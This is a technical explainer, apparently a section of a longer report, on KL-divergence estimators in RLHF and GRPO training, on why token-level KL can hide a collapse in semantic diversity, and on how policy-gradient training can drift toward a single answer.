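If a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference policy gives each 0.5, the reverse KL is 0.020. The single-sample estimator k1 has a standard deviation of 0.199, about ten times the KL, while k3 has a standard deviation of 0.0055. k3's lower variance disappears as the policy moves away from the reference. At probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, both estimators have a standard deviation of about 0.67.

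Schulman's post is about estimating the value of KL, but training uses its gradient. An unbiased, low-variance estimator of the value can still give the wrong gradient when differentiated.

### In the reward or in the loss

When the policy's parameters change, the average of an estimate k changes for two reasons. The formula gives a different value for each token, and the policy samples the tokens at different rates. The full gradient has a term for each:

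average of ∇k + average of k ∇log π.

If developers add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it, they get only the first term, because the software treats the sampled tokens as fixed. If they subtract it from the reward, they get only the second, because reinforcement learning treats the estimate as a fixed score. RLHF with PPO traditionally puts k1 in the reward, whereas GRPO puts k3 in the loss.

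A two-token example shows the difference. The policy gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1, and the reference policy gives each 0.5. A single logit controls the policy, and raising it makes A more probable. The reverse KL is 0.368 and its gradient with respect to the logit is 0.198, so a step that reduces KL lowers the logit and moves probability back to B.

| Estimate | Value for A | Value for B | Average value | Average gradient in the loss | Average gradient in the reward |
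|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.198 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.198 | −0.101 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.400 | −0.202 |

In the loss, k1 has no effect on average. Its gradient is 0.1 when the policy samples A (90% of the time) and −0.9 when it samples B (10% of the time), so the average is zero. k2 gives the correct gradient on average, although its average value is wrong. The average gradient of k3 is 0.4, which is twice the correct value and equals the gradient of forward KL.

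In the reward, k1 gives the correct gradient, but k3 gives one with the wrong sign. k3 penalizes both tokens, and it penalizes B more, even though the policy already uses B too little, so training would make B even rarer. Using k3 in both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient, since 0.400 − 0.202 = 0.198.

Tang and Munos (2025) proved in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that the results for the loss hold in general. They also showed that the strength of GRPO's penalty is a side effect of the term r − 1, which is added to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by any constant leaves the average of k3 unchanged but multiplies the gradient by the same constant. With a constant of zero, the formula becomes k1 and the penalty vanishes. Tang and Munos therefore regard the usual implementation as a bug rather than a design choice.

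GRPO's term applies forward KL to each next token, but only after text that the trained policy wrote, so for answers longer than one token it is not quite forward KL either. If the policy has stopped beginning lighthouse stories with the child's letter, the penalty can still favor the letter's first word, but it cannot preserve the sentences that would have followed.

### The rare token that carries the correction

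How much the wrong gradient matters depends on how far the policy has moved. With the same uniform reference, three policies compare as follows:

| Policy (A, B) | Reverse KL | Reverse-KL gradient | Average gradient of k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.097 | 0.100 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.198 | 0.400 |
| 0.999, 0.001 | 0.685 | 0.007 | 0.499 |

Near the reference policy, the two gradients are almost equal. In the last row, the reverse-KL gradient is almost zero, as it was for the underrated token in the distillation example. The gradient of k3 is about 70 times as large, which suggests that GRPO's term should be very effective at restoring probability to a token after the policy has reduced it to nearly zero.

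A small sample usually misses that token. When the policy samples A, the gradient of k3 is 0.0005. When it samples B, r is 500 and the gradient is about 499. B therefore supplies 99.9% of the average gradient, but 16 samples have a 98% chance of containing no B. In those batches, the pull toward the reference policy is a thousandth of its average. When one of the 16 samples is B, the pull is about 62 times the average, and training code that caps the size of each update will remove most of it.

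k3 also underestimates the reported KL in a batch without B. It gives 0.19, less than a third of the true value, while k1 gives 0.69, which is almost exact. A low k3 reading can therefore mean either that the policy has stayed close to the reference or that it has nearly stopped producing an output the reference often produces.

Developers can avoid this by not relying on a single sampled token. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* derives an estimator that computes the KL at each position exactly, along with an unbiased version for the gradient. This requires storing the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which takes a lot of memory. To reduce memory use, Zhang and Ba propose calculating the KL exactly for only the most probable tokens and sampling one more token to represent the rest. For forward KL, they choose the most probable tokens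 under the reference policy, so those tokens stay in the calculation even if the trained policy no longer produces them.

In one test, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to answer questions with a search engine. All the runs compared here penalized departure from a moving average of past policies instead of a fixed reference. Average accuracy over seven datasets was 34.8% with k3 in the loss and 42.3% with the more exact forward KL. On average, both gradients point in the direction of the forward KL gradient, so most of the gain probably came from reducing noise.

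### How much the bias matters in training

Tang and Munos first tested the estimates on a problem with 100 possible answers, where they could calculate the correct optimum. When they combined a reward with k3 in the loss, the policy approached the optimum for a forward-KL penalty instead of the reverse-KL penalty in the stated objective. With k1 in the loss and no reward, the policy drifted away from the reference because the updates were only noise.

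The difference was harder to find when Tang and Munos trained a language model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on mathematics with a verifiable reward and β = 0.001. The runs with k3 in the loss and with the correct token-level gradient reached about the same reward at the same reverse KL. Tang and Munos suggest that the policy had stayed close enough to the reference for the direction of the KL not to matter, as in the first row of the table above, and that longer runs might differ.

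Distillation provided a test case with a large KL. An 8-billion-parameter student trained on text it generated itself to minimize reverse KL to a 70-billion-parameter teacher. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced reverse KL, while using the k3 estimator in the loss reduced it little.

The broadest comparison of placements is by Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 problems from MATH with four values of beta between 0.05 and 1. Every update used fresh samples from the current policy.

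| Placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus token-level forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every beta |
| k3 in the loss | Token-level forward KL | Stable |

"Collapse" here means that training failed and accuracy on test problems fell, not that diversity collapsed. The failures with k3 in the reward fit the two-token example, where that placement pushes the policy away from the reference. The instability with k1 in the loss is less consistent. For Llama, only β = 0.1 was stable. For Qwen, β = 0.05 was stable and β = 1 was not, but the paper's text and a figure caption disagree about β = 0.1.

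Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable placements. At β = 0.05, Qwen did better with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. The average relative gain was 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain, and 6.21% on two mathematics tests. Llama's gain was larger in mathematics (15.94%) than outside the domain (3.65%). A relative gain of 6.21% on a score of 50% would be about 3 percentage points.

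Part of the advantage may come from the strength of the penalty, which can differ between the two gradients at the same beta. Accuracy fell as beta rose in both stable configurations. In another test, on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, the run with no KL penalty did best. Any change that weakened the penalty might therefore have raised accuracy.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the gradient itself matters. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen with k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient. At β = 0.1, this did better on every test than k3 in the loss alone, and better on the questions outside mathematics than k1 in the reward.

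### Effects on later tokens

GRPO's KL term also ignores how the choice of one token affects the KL at later tokens, even if developers replace k3 with an estimate that has the correct gradient at each token. Suppose an answer begins with X or Y, and the policy and the reference both give each a probability of 0.5. After X the two policies agree, but after Y their KL is 1, so the KL for whole answers is 0.5. The policy could lower it by choosing X more often. A penalty in the loss doesn't push the policy toward X, because the KL at the first token is already zero, so the penalty changes only the probabilities of tokens that follow Y.

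When k1 is in the reward, the penalty for later tokens counts against earlier token choices. However, Yao and colleagues found that this placement made training fail on all three Qwen3 models they tried, which seems to contradict Shah and colleagues.

The likely reason is how GRPO scales rewards. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are correct. Their rewards are equal, so their advantages are zero and the prompt has no effect. If the code first subtracts KL penalties that differ by a few thousandths, the rewards are no longer equal, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns those differences into advantages of around 1. Beta then no longer controls the size of the penalty. For these experiments, Shah and colleagues used RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. Yao and colleagues' own method avoids the problem by subtracting its KL term, a sum of k1 values, after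 calculating GRPO's advantages.

Zhang and Ba argue that when training reasoning models, the penalty on each token should not count later tokens at all, because each early token in a long answer would then be penalized for thousands of later choices. As evidence, they cite WARP, an existing method that penalizes whole answers, which reached 10.6% on their search tasks, compared with 31.2% for ordinary GRPO. WARP and GRPO differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of later tokens. Shah and colleagues limited answers in their mathematics runs to 1,024 tokens, which may have made a whole-answer penalty easier to use.

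### Samples from an older policy

All of these results assume that the current policy generated the sampled tokens. To save time, developers often make several updates on one batch, or generate answers on one set of machines while another updates the policy. The samples then come from an older policy, so the averages are wrong. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on such tokens k3 estimates neither direction of KL.

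In the two-token example, suppose the older policy gave A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the current one gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Over the older policy's samples, k3 averages 0.59 and k1 averages 0.15, but the true reverse KL is 0.368. The standard correction multiplies each sample by an importance weight, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. With weights of 1.125 for A and 0.5 for B, both averages equal 0.368.

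Importance weights correct for samples drawn from an older policy, but a weight treated as a constant during differentiation does not correct the gradient of k3. To correct it, Zhang and Ba multiply k3 by the token's probability divided by a frozen copy of that probability. This ratio equals 1, so the value of k3 stays the same, but differentiating the ratio adds the missing term and gives the reverse-KL gradient. They recommend keeping the ratio separate from the importance weight because the ratio changes the direction of the KL rather than correcting for old samples.

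Neither correction accounts for later tokens. Accounting for them exactly with old samples requires weighting each whole answer by the product of its token weights. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more probable, the product is about 21,000, so a few answers can dominate an update. Practical methods weight each token separately, which introduces some bias. Yao and colleagues include their KL term in the advantage, so it gets the same token-level weight as the reward. GRPO normally adds its KL term to the loss separately, without this weight.

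A KL penalty with a biased gradient can still stabilize training. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a number puzzle, using answers sampled from much older versions of the policy. Under these conditions, none of the four combinations of estimator (k1 or k3) and placement (reward or loss) gave a correct gradient for whole answers. Training was still stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but it was unstable with the other two combinations and with no KL term.

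### What the estimators imply for diversity

GRPO's usual KL term, k3 in the loss, has a forward-KL gradient at each token, so it is not a clean test of reverse KL. Whether a run with this term loses or keeps its diversity, the result cannot simply be attributed to a reverse-KL penalty. A study of KL direction that uses this term as its reverse-KL condition may be comparing two versions of forward KL that differ mainly in where their samples come from.

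Evidence on whether the bias itself causes diversity collapse is so far limited and inconsistent. Shah and colleagues' main evaluations measured accuracy, but an appendix reports that Qwen's entropy was lower with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. Zhang and Ba used more exact estimators and similarly found that forward KL kept token entropy higher than reverse KL for most of training. These results suggest that GRPO's bias toward forward KL would keep entropy higher.

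Yao and colleagues found the opposite on their largest model, where their reverse-KL correction ended with higher entropy than the usual penalty in the loss. They also measured pass@16, which averages out as follows over six mathematics tests:

| Model | Before training | No KL term | KL in the loss | KL including later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 36.2 | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
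| Qwen3-4B-Base | 47.5 | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 55.6 | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

The correction helped the largest model considerably and the smallest slightly, but the 4-billion-parameter model did better with the usual term. Every trained model scored well above its base model, so none of these runs shows a collapse that the choice of estimator could explain.

None of these studies measured semantic diversity or variety among correct answers. To show that estimator bias causes collapse, researchers would need to train the same model both with k3 in the loss and, separately, with a correct KL gradient, match the runs for accuracy and distance from the reference model, and compare the variety of their correct answers. The bias is not necessary for collapse, because Olmo's Instruct version lost variety among its correct GSM8K solutions during a reinforcement learning stage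 that had no KL term.

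## Can a small token-level KL hide a large loss of semantic diversity?

A small token-level KL can hide a large loss of semantic diversity, even when the KL is computed exactly. Developers often average KL over tokens, but a story can lose most of its variety of meaning at a few tokens out of hundreds. The mode-seeking account predicts little diversity loss when the measured KL is small. Whether this is true depends on if the KL is measured over whole answers or averaged over tokens.

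### From tokens to whole answers

A model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, so the log-ratio between two models for the whole answer is the sum of their log-ratios for the tokens. Averaging over the trained policy's samples gives the chain rule for KL:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₜ average of KL(π(next token | text so far) ‖ π₀(next token | text so far)),

where t runs over positions and the trained policy writes the text so far. The KL for whole answers, or sequence KL, is therefore the sum of the expected token KLs.

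Suppose a base model picks a hero's name uniformly from 20 names, each one token long, and the tuned model always picks Elias. After any given name, the two models have the same distribution over continuations. Reverse KL is ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats, at the name and zero everywhere else. Over a 500-token story, that averages 0.006 nats per token.

A model could reach the same average token-level KL by shifting each of 500 two-way choices from 50:50 to about 55.5:44.5. Each choice would keep 99% of its entropy, so the stories would vary almost as much as before. The sequence KL is also about 3 nats in both cases, so we can't tell from either figure alone whether the hero's name has collapsed.

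The per-token figure also depends on length. If the stories grow to 1,000 tokens and nothing else changes, it halves to 0.003. In a 5,000-token math solution, 0.001 nats per token adds up to 5 nats, enough to reduce 148 equally likely methods to one.

A penalty on sequence KL does increase when names are lost, but the increase may be small. At β = 0.1, the penalty for always choosing Elias is 0.3 units of reward. At β = 0.001 it is 0.003, so a very slightly higher reward for Elias would outweigh it.

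### The least KL that a collapse requires

Differences in meaning usually involve more than one token. To cover the general case, sort all possible answers into groups by meaning. Applying the chain rule to the meaning and then to the wording gives

KL over answers = KL over meanings + average KL over wordings within each meaning.

By the data-processing inequality, grouping answers by meaning cannot increase the KL between two models, so the KL over answers is at least as large as the KL over meanings. If the base model gives M meanings equal probability and the tuned model uses only one, the KL over meanings is ln M. The collapse therefore requires at least ln M nats of sequence KL, however the change is spread over the tokens.

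The same argument covers partial collapse. Measured as the exponential of entropy, the effective number of meanings that remain is at least

M × exp(−sequence KL).

With 20 equally likely meanings, a sequence KL of 0.1 nats leaves at least 18 of them, and a KL of 1 nat leaves at least 7. At 3 nats, the bound no longer rules out collapse to a single meaning.

A sufficiently small sequence KL therefore guarantees a small loss of semantic diversity in this case, as the mode-seeking account predicts. But a large sequence KL doesn't imply a large loss, because the change may be only in wording. The guarantee is also weaker if one name is already common in the base model's stories. If 40% of them use Elias, using it in all of them requires a KL of only −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats.

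### Forward KL when alternatives almost disappear

Forward KL averages over the base model's stories, 95% of which use a name other than Elias. The table shows what happens as the tuned model gives less and less probability to the other 19 names, divided equally among them.

| Combined share of the other 19 names | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Forward KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.38 | 1.99 | 0.004 |
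| 1% | 2.91 | 4.18 | 0.008 |
| 0.01% | 2.99 | 8.55 | 0.017 |
| 0.0001% | 3.00 | 12.9 | 0.026 |
| 0 | 3.00 | infinite | infinite |

As with the child's letter in the lighthouse example, forward KL keeps growing while reverse KL levels off. Here, forward KL grows by about 4.4 nats each time the other names' combined share falls by a factor of 100. Yet even when that share is one in a million, forward KL averages only 0.026 nats per token. Averaging over a long answer makes the per-token KL small in either direction.

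Many sampling methods discard the least likely tokens, giving them a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax never does. KL can then be undefined. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) gives this as one reason for using Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. That limit makes it insensitive to how many alternatives disappear. Collapsing 20 equally likely names into one gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.59, and collapsing 100 gives 0.67, while reverse KL rises from 3.0 to 4.6.

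### How few tokens carry the change

Early comparisons of base and post-trained models suggested that most tokens change little. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 requests by taking its most probable token at every step, then checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. On average, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Across three pairs of models, only 5 to 7% of tokens ranked lower than third. Many of these were stylistic or structural words, such as "However" and "Here". The KL between the models was higher early in the answer than later.

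Comparing token ranks can miss a collapse altogether. If the base model gives Elias a probability of 6% and each of the other 19 names slightly less than 5%, Elias ranks first both before and after the collapse, so this method counts the position as unchanged. *Nudging* (2024) also found that base and post-trained models disagreed more often where the base model was uncertain, so the positions that do change tend to be those with variety to lose.

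*The Imitation Game* (2026) reports that after SFT, 78.9% of tokens on reasoning and mathematics problems were still the base model's first choice, and 5.5% ranked below its top three. This is close to the earlier count. GRPO's changes were more selective than SFT's.

*Sparse but Critical* compares probabilities rather than ranks, using answers to AIME 2024 problems from versions of Qwen2.5-32B trained with verifiable rewards. The divergence from the base model was near zero at more than 98% of positions after training with SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe, and at more than 83% after DAPO, a GRPO variant that limits updates less strictly and has no KL penalty. SFT changed many more positions. A model can therefore stay close to its base at most tokens even without a KL penalty.

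The few changed tokens strongly affected accuracy. When the base model wrote the answers with a small fraction of tokens substituted from the trained model, accuracy rose toward the trained model's level. Substituting a similarly small number of base-model tokens into the trained model's answers brought accuracy back down to the base level. The experiment didn't measure diversity, but it supports the premise that a few tokens can determine how a long answer turns out.

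### The branching factor

Entropy also follows a chain rule, so the entropy of whole answers is the sum of the expected token entropies. Yang, Li and Holtzman (*LLM Probability Concentration*, 2025) divide this sum by the answer's length and take the exponential. They call the result the branching factor, the effective number of choices for the next token.

In Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, the branching factor was typically two to five times lower after post-training. At the start of an answer it sometimes fell from about 12 to 1.2, a loss of 2.3 nats of entropy at a single position. The branching factor also declined over the course of an answer in base models, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. Replacing the text so far with random tokens temporarily raised it again. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same positions.

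Yang and colleagues also tested whether a few words are enough to narrow a base model's output. The base version of Llama-3-70B wrote most of each answer, and the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a word whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. Most of these insertions came early, and the branching factor then dropped quickly. Yang and colleagues infer that post-training steers the model onto predictable paths that the base model already contains. If so, a tuned model that always opens with "Sure" can lose variety in the rest of the answer too. Its token-level KL there would still be close to zero, because the base model would continue from "Sure" in much the same way.

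In full post-training, the change in token entropy is often large enough to show up in an average. For stories from one series of public checkpoints, the branching factor fell from 4.05 for the base model to 2.35 after SFT, a loss of 0.54 nats per token. It then fell to about 2.17 after either DPO or PPO, a further loss of only 0.08. In OLMo-2, SFT lowered the branching factor more than DPO did at 7 billion parameters (42.3% against 20.5%), but less at 13 billion (14.9% against 25.6%). A collapse limited to a few decisions would be easier to miss, because the branching factor is an average over tokens. In the example of the hero's name, losing 19 of the 20 names lowers the branching factor by only 0.6%.

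### Choosing evenly among five numbers

When an answer is one token long, no other tokens dilute the change. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose a number from 1 to 5 with equal probability. At a temperature of 1, it gave the same number in 94.3% of calls. For five other target distributions, such as one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, it gave a single answer in at least 98% of calls.

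When five other models made the same even choice among five numbers, the share of calls giving the most common answer ranged from 46% for GPT-5.4 to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 94% figure is therefore not typical of instruction-tuned models in general, although all five models also favored some number over the others.

Jang and colleagues compared three smaller models with their base versions using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. A model that always gives the same one of five options has a distance of 0.8 from a model that gives all five with equal probability.

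| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 | 0.80 |

The base models saw three worked examples before each request, while the tuned models used a chat template, so part of the gap could come from the prompts. Jang and colleagues removed this difference in a further test by keeping the prompt fixed and adding increasing fractions of the weight change between base and tuned Qwen2.5 to the base weights. The average distance over five target distributions rose steadily from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it.

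The study did not measure KL, but the ln M bound gives its minimum. If a base model chooses evenly among five numbers, always giving the same one requires a KL of at least ln 5, or 1.6 nats. That is 1.6 nats per token in a one-token answer, but only 0.003 per token if the model makes the same choice inside a 500-token answer.

### Constant entropy in image models

In some image generators, entropy fails to detect a collapse for a different reason. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that turn random noise into a picture through a series of steps. At each step the model predicts an average, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise of a preset size. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its spread, and reinforcement learning moves only the centers, so the policy entropy stays the same. Yet the pictures became more alike during training with a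 version of GRPO for these models.

Suppose random noise in the early steps steers half of a model's portraits toward indoor backgrounds and half toward outdoor ones. Training can shift the predicted averages so that both groups end up with indoor backgrounds, without changing how noisy each step is.

Token entropy in a language model can fall, and it does fall at the hero's name, but averaging over the story makes the drop look small. In these image models there is no drop to find. KL does not have this blind spot, because for two Gaussians with the same variance s² it equals

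(distance between the centers)² / 2s²,

which grows as training moves the centers.

Tan and colleagues blame the collapse on the mode-seeking nature of policy gradients. They show that an update follows the gradient of

−KL(p ‖ p_A) + KL(p ‖ p_old),

where p is the policy, p_old is the policy before the update, and p_A is p_old reweighted by the exponential of each picture's advantage. The identity is correct, but expanding the two KL terms leaves only the average advantage minus a constant. It restates reward maximization in the notation of reverse KL, so it is not evidence that the direction of KL caused the collapse. Their proposed remedy measures spread among features from an image-recognition or scoring network, where differences between pictures are closer to those that people notice.

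### What to measure alongside KL

None of these studies reports both sequence KL and semantic diversity for the same language models, so they don't directly test the prediction that diversity loss grows with KL. A direct test would need to measure sequence KL, entropy at decision points and the number of semantic clusters.

Developers should report sequence KL as a total per answer, separately for each kind of prompt. If 5% of prompts ask for a story, and lost names add 3 nats to the KL of each story, the average over all prompts is only 0.15 nats. Developers should also name the model they measure KL from, because KL from an SFT model doesn't count meanings lost during SFT. The estimator matters too, because k3 gives 2.05 nats instead of 3.0 when the tuned model never picks the other 19 names.

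Researchers can find where a tuned model lost choices by comparing the entropy of its next-token probabilities with the base model's at decision points, where the base model has several likely continuations, such as just before the hero's name. Both models continue the same beginnings, written by the base model, because the tuned model may rarely reach those points by itself. This method works less well for a plot that takes shape gradually over many tokens.

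Average token entropy is a less dependable substitute, partly because post-training changes the length of answers. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) found that longer answers from base models tended to be more predictable per token, and that fine-tuning mostly weakened or reversed this pattern. With length, task and prompt controlled for, the association between entropy per token and semantic diversity was nearly three times as strong in fine-tuned models as in base models. The same entropy can therefore correspond to different amounts of semantic diversity before and after post-training.

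Semantic clusters measure variety in meaning. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) has a language model judge whether each pair of answers is similar, links the similar pairs, and counts every connected group as one cluster. It then measures diversity by the entropy of the cluster sizes. However, a chain of similar pairs can join two answers that have little in common. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found that this kind of entropy correlates unevenly with other diversity measures, most of which capture wording. It can even move in the opposite direction from them, as it did in Olmo 3's stories.

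*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* provides the closest real counterpart to the example of the hero's name. A judge model gave each story one-word labels for eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location and the genre, and the researchers averaged the entropy of the labels. Larger models lost more variety, both among Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models and in the paper's own SFT runs, even though their base versions started with more. The paper also points out that a KL constraint doesn't distinguish properties a developer wants to preserve from those that training should change.

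Label and cluster counts need enough samples. If 20 names are equally likely, 16 stories will contain only about 11 of them on average, so a small sample makes the base model look less varied than it is and understates the loss of diversity.

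## Do trained policies lose more diversity than the optimum implies?

Trained policies can lose far more diversity than the KL-regularized optimum implies, even when several answers earn the same reward. Researchers have shown this clearly on small problems where they can calculate the optimum. The evidence from language models is weaker because most studies compare the trained model with its starting point, not with an estimate of the optimum.

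*Conditioning Predictive Models* already cited mode collapse in 2023 as one way that models trained with reinforcement learning depart from the theoretical optimum when they shouldn't, but it did not measure the departure.

### Two parts of the gap

Skobelev and colleagues give an identity that separates two reasons why a model may repeat itself more than people do. Write C for the collision probability (the chance that two independent answers match), p for the human target, G for the KL-regularized optimum and π for the trained policy. Then

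average C(π) − C(p) = [average C(π) − C(G)] + [C(G) − C(p)],

where the averages are over training runs. The first bracket is the trained policy's excess over the optimum, which can come from limited data, a limited network or imperfect training. The second is the part that the objective itself asks for. Skobelev and colleagues present this as bookkeeping and did not estimate either bracket.

In the earlier example, the reference policy gives correct answer A a probability of 0.4, correct answer B 0.1 and a wrong answer 0.5. Suppose people give A and B equally often, so C(p) is 0.5. At β = 0.1 the optimum is 80% A and 20% B, and C(G) is 0.68. If the trained policy gives A 96% of the time, B 3% and the wrong answer 1%, its collision probability is 0.92. The objective accounts for 0.18 of the 0.42 gap between C(p) and the trained policy's collision probability, and the remaining 0.24 is the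 excess.

Without a KL penalty, every mixture of A and B is optimal, so the split depends on which optimum we choose for comparison. The natural choice is the filtered model (the reference policy with its wrong answers removed).

### Estimating the optimum

When there are only a few possible answers, researchers can calculate G directly. A language model has too many answers to list, but researchers can sample from the reference policy and weight each sample by exp(R/β). With a verifiable reward and a small β, this amounts to discarding the wrong answers, so the variety among the reference policy's correct answers estimates the variety at the optimum.

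Rearranging the earlier formula for the objective gives a policy's distance from the optimum, which is the quantity that PPO minimizes according to *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024):

KL(π ‖ G) = log Z − J(π)/β,

where J(π) is the policy's score and Z is the average of exp(R/β) over the reference policy's answers. For a policy that is always correct, and a small β, this simplifies to

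KL(π ‖ π₀) − log(1/ρ),

where ρ is the reference policy's success rate on the prompt. In the example ρ is 0.5, so perfect accuracy requires only 0.69 nats of KL. A policy that always answers A uses 0.92 nats, which puts it 0.22 nats from the optimum. Developers could calculate this for real models from the total KL per answer and the starting model's success rate. In long answers, some of the excess would reflect changes in wording rather than meaning.

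Reweighting reference samples becomes unreliable when good answers are rare. If the reference policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 10,000 samples yield about one correct answer. With graded rewards, reweighting becomes unreliable sooner. If reward-model scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3β, about 8,100 reference samples carry as much information as one sample from the optimum.

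More elaborate samplers have their own errors on long text. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts from a complete answer and repeatedly rewrites part of it, accepting or rejecting each change according to the target's probabilities. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, say the standard version takes a lot of compute and explores slowly, because it picks places to rewrite at random although the target differs from the base model mainly at a few uncertain decisions. Sequential Monte Carlo instead builds many answers in parallel, copying partial answers with high weights and dropping the others. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) warns that this reduces variety among the partial answers, and that the weights poorly predict which of them will end up correct.

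The two methods can be biased in opposite directions. An MCMC chain that starts from a base-model answer and stops too early will look too much like the base model, while repeated copying can make the optimum look narrower than it is. Collisions are also hard to measure because two long answers almost never match word for word, so Skobelev and colleagues used structural similarity to compare computer programs.

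### Equal rewards, unequal updates

Ordinary policy gradient can favor one of two equally good answers even when there is no sampling noise. If each answer has its own logit, the gradient of expected reward with respect to answer i's logit is

π(i) [R(i) − average reward].

The average reward in the example starts at 0.5, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.5. A's logit therefore grows at a rate of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and B's at 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, while the wrong answer's logit falls at a rate of 0.25. A's update is four times as large as B's because A is four times as common, so the ratio of A's probability to B's increases.

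Following the exact gradient without a KL penalty gives these ratios as the errors disappear:

| Share of wrong answers | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 4:1 |
| 10% | 9.8:1 |
| 1% | 30:1 |
| 0.1% | 93:1 |

When 1% of answers are still wrong, ten samples have a 28% chance of including B at least once. With the original 4:1 ratio and the same accuracy, the chance would be 89%. The objective scores these two policies equally, so the difference comes entirely from the path training took.

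The natural gradient avoids this. It measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change instead of how much the logits change, so the log-ratio of two answers changes at the rate R(i) − R(j). That rate is zero for A and B, so their ratio stays at 4:1. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) analyzes a closely related update, which maximizes an improvement signal minus β times the KL from the policy that collected the data. When that signal is the reward, each step multiplies every probability by exp(R/β) and rescales. After n steps from the reference policy, the policy is exactly the KL-regularized optimum for a penalty of β/n.

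Real training matches neither calculation exactly, since a network's answers share parameters and its optimizer rescales the gradient.

### Drift toward a single answer

Sampling adds another source of collapse. Suppose training has removed every error and left two correct answers, A at 80% and B at 20%. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, raises the probability of whatever it samples in proportion to the reward. With a reward of 1, a step size of 1 and no baseline, sampling A raises the log-odds of A over B by 0.4, and sampling B lowers them by 1.6. These changes average out to zero because A is sampled four times as often, but they don't cancel in any particular run. Once one answer dominates, the policy rarely samples the other, so the odds tend to get stuck near an extreme.

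Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, prove that under policy gradient with rewards of 0 and 1, once the model makes no errors, the expected KL divergence from the uniform distribution over correct choices to the policy never decreases from one step to the next.

They also trained a one-layer transformer to find routes through a graph with 100 nodes. They first used SFT on ten random routes for each pair of endpoints in the training set, then policy gradient with no KL penalty. Accuracy on the training pairs reached 100%, but the number of different correct routes in 100 samples kept falling until the model gave only one per pair. The network's limits don't explain this, because a policy that chooses evenly among the valid next nodes would be just as accurate. Continued training also lowered accuracy on new pairs.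 A KL penalty kept more routes in use but somewhat reduced accuracy on the training pairs.

Dang and colleagues prove the strongest result of this kind. With probability one, REINFORCE and GRPO without a KL penalty end up giving a single answer. The theorem assumes one prompt with K equally good answers, each with a reward of 1, and one bad answer with a reward of 0. It also assumes that each answer has its own logit, the step size is small enough, and training continues forever.

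The proof has three steps:

- The bad answer's logit can only fall, so its probability goes to zero.
- Among the good answers, a higher logit means a larger expected increase, so the leader tends to pull ahead.
- The odds against the leading answer shrink on average at every update, as long as the updates keep some randomness, and must eventually reach zero.

Chance can decide which answer wins, and it need not be the one that was most common at the start.

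The argument has a gap for GRPO, which makes no update when every answer in a group is correct. The proof puts a lower limit on the randomness of updates from groups that contain an error, but it doesn't account for how rare those groups become as errors disappear. The conclusion may still hold, since errors never vanish entirely, but the collapse could be extremely slow. The theorem doesn't give the time to collapse for either method. Olmo's RL-Zero models, which were also trained without a penalty, still had 93% of the base model's diversity at the end of training.

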